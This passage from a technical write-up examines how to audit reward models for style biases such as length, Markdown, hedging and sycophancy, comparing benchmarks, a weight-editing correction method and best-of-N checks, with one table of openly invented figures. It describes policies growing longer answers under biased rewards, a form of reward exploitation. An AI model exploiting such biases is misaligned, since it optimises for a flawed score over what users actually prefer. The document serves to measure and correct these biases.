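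Two models count as disagreeing only when the signs of their biases are clear and opposite. If one sign is clear and the other is unclear, the second model may have the same preference to a lesser degree.

### What existing benchmarks can detect

Three benchmarks already test reward models on style, but some of them can detect a preference in only one direction.

Reporting both easy and hard accuracy on RM-Bench can reveal a style bias in either direction, since a preference for the richer style lowers hard accuracy and a preference against it lowers easy accuracy. The table gives both figures for seven reward models, as listed in *Patterning in Practice*.

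| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Easy minus hard (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias | 83.9% | 56.9% | 27.0 |
| Nemotron-340B | 81.0% | 56.1% | 24.9 |
| ArmoRM | 80.4% | 55.8% | 24.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 90.3% | 54.8% | 35.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 91.9% | 70.1% | 21.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 97.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, 40 million pairs | 97.6% | 93.5% | 4.1 |

All seven models favour the richer style, including three Skywork models that penalised verbose maths answers in Fein and colleagues' test. Both results could be right, because the richer style includes Markdown and RM-Bench covers chat, code and safety as well as maths. An auditor can separate the effect of length from that of formatting by comparing concise answers with detailed plain-text answers, and detailed plain-text answers with Markdown ones.

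The size of the gap is harder to interpret because it shrinks as a model gets better at judging answers. Suppose the richer style always adds 0.5 points to an answer's score and, when styles match, the right answer's lead varies across questions with a standard deviation of 1. If that lead averages 0.5 points, easy accuracy exceeds hard accuracy by 34 percentage points. If it averages 1.5 points, the gap is only 14 percentage points, though the style bonus is the same. Skywork-Llama-8B's small gap may reflect its accuracy as much as any neutrality about style.

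Arena-StyleConflict comes from *BiasReducer*, which drew 1,000 pairs of responses from votes in Chatbot Arena. In each pair, the user preferred the shorter response, and the other is at least 1.3 times as long and has at least as much Markdown. The benchmark can detect a preference for long, formatted responses but not the opposite preference, because a reward model that always chose the shorter response would score 100%.

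JudgeBiasBench covers more features, including assertiveness and sycophancy, but it has the same limitation if the added feature is always in the worse response.

| Benchmark | Does liking the feature lower the score? | Does disliking it lower the score? |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy and hard | Yes, on hard | Yes, on easy |
| RM-Bench, hard only | Yes | No |
| Arena-StyleConflict | Yes | No |
| JudgeBiasBench | Yes | Not if the worse response always has the feature |

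A one-directional benchmark becomes usable with a mirrored half. For Arena-StyleConflict, that would be 1,000 pairs in which users preferred the longer response.

### A correction tested on one-directional benchmarks

The evaluation of *BiasReducer* shows why the direction of a benchmark matters. The method changes only the final step of a reward model, in which a list of weights $w$ turns the internal state $h$ into a score. For each of seven attributes, including length, confidence and hedging, it learns a direction $C$ in the internal state that varies with the attribute. It then edits the weights:

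$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C.$$

This gives $w'^\top C = (1-\lambda)\,w^\top C$, so, as with null-space projection, a strength of 1 removes the reward's linear relation to the learned measure of the attribute, and a larger strength reverses it. The method uses the strength, up to 2, that changes the rewards most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than 2 points. Then, without using data on which responses people preferred, it selects up to four attributes to correct for each new dataset.

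The table gives accuracy before and after correction on the three benchmarks, with only the hard comparisons from RM-Bench.

| Reward model | RM-Bench, hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | 60.0% → 66.9% | 22.9% → 39.7% | 73.9% → 75.6% |
| GRM-3B | 48.9% → 54.1% | 36.2% → 43.6% | 70.1% → 78.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% → 55.4% | 20.3% → 56.1% | 63.2% → 76.6% |
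| InternLM2-7B | 58.3% → 63.9% | 50.7% → 69.6% | 57.8% → 63.7% |
| GRM-8B | 50.9% → 63.9% | 34.1% → 45.2% | 70.1% → 74.7% |

Correction improved every figure, by averages of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. Before correction, four of the five models usually chose the longer response on Arena-StyleConflict, although people had chosen the shorter one every time. This is good evidence that all four favor length on such pairs.

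The corrected models may not be neutral. For Skywork-Qwen-1.7B on Arena-StyleConflict, the length correction had a strength of at least 1.5, enough to reverse the reward's relation to the learned measure of length. A single correction gained 4.0 points with the strength fixed at 1 and 16.4 points with the chosen strength. This model still preferred the longer response in about 60% of the pairs, so its overall preference on this benchmark had not reversed. But if the stronger correction had created a preference for short answers elsewhere, that preference would not have lowered any of these three scores. Reporting results on RM-Bench's easy comparisons would have been a simple check.

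Corrections again transferred poorly between models. Applying the sycophancy correction everywhere raised GRM-8B's accuracy on the hard comparisons by 11.0 points but lowered RM-Mistral-7B's by 0.7 points.

The tests on language models are more reassuring. *BiasReducer* trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO against RM-Mistral-7B. The average answer grew from 274 words to 331 with the original reward model and to 285 with the corrected one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of these answers at 4.29 and 4.53 out of 10, respectively. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answers averaged 318 words with the original reward model and 291 with the corrected one, with nearly equal quality. These figures come from 100 prompts. The evaluator also checked for unsupported confidence, but the results cover only quality, verbosity, sycophancy and length. An auditor would most want to see the confidence results, because a length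 penalty may shift pressure towards confident wording.

### Reporting the signs and checking them under selection

A report should give enough detail to show why a sign counts as clear. The table below uses invented figures for two reward models and two features, with 400 pairs per column. The mean differences are in standard deviations of each model's rewards for answers to the same prompt, because raw scores have no common unit across models.

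| | Hedge, model A | Hedge, model B | Bold text, model A | Bold text, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Factual, wrong answers | Factual, wrong answers | How-to guides | How-to guides |
| Skew rate (95% interval) | 12% (9–16) | 46% (41–51) | 81% (77–85) | 58% (53–63) |
| Skew rate in each half | 11%, 13% | 49%, 43% | 80%, 82% | 57%, 59% |
| Mean difference (95% interval) | −0.9 (−1.0 to −0.8) | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.05) | 0.4 (0.3 to 0.5) | −0.2 (−0.3 to −0.1) |
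| Sign | Negative | No clear sign | Positive | No clear sign |
| Standard | Above 50% | Above 50% | 70% of people prefer bold | 70% of people prefer bold |
| Share with the feature, before and after best-of-16 | 20% → 9% | 20% → 21% | 35% → 52% | 35% → 33% |

Model B's result for bold text has no clear sign because its two measures conflict. The model scores the bold version higher in most pairs but much lower in a few. A report that gave only the skew rate would list models A and B as agreeing.

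The test in the last row shows whether the sign affects which responses a reward model selects. The auditor samples 16 answers per prompt from the language model that the developer plans to train and keeps the answer that each reward model scores highest. The auditor then compares how common the feature is among each reward model's kept answers with how common it is among all the sampled answers. With 500 prompts, if 20% of the kept answers have the feature, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points.

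Best-of-N results can contradict results from edited pairs. Hahm and colleagues found that four reward models usually scored text higher without a keyword, but gave higher average rewards to responses containing it during best-of-N sampling. Those responses may have been better in other ways, so selection could make a feature more common even though the feature itself lowers the reward.

A second, balanced pool can separate the effect of the feature from the effect of the content it appears with. For every answer, the auditor adds a copy with the feature added or removed, so exactly half of the pool has the feature and its presence is unrelated to the content. If fewer than half of the selected answers contain the feature, the reward model penalises it among the top-scoring answers, which are the ones that training reinforces. The natural pool shows how selection would change this language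 model's output, and the balanced pool shows how much of that change comes from the feature itself.

Best-of-N selection still optimizes the reward less strongly than reinforcement learning does, and no score computed from fixed responses can always predict the outcome of training. If the natural pool and the edited pairs give opposite signs for a bias, a short training run with each reward model is worthwhile.
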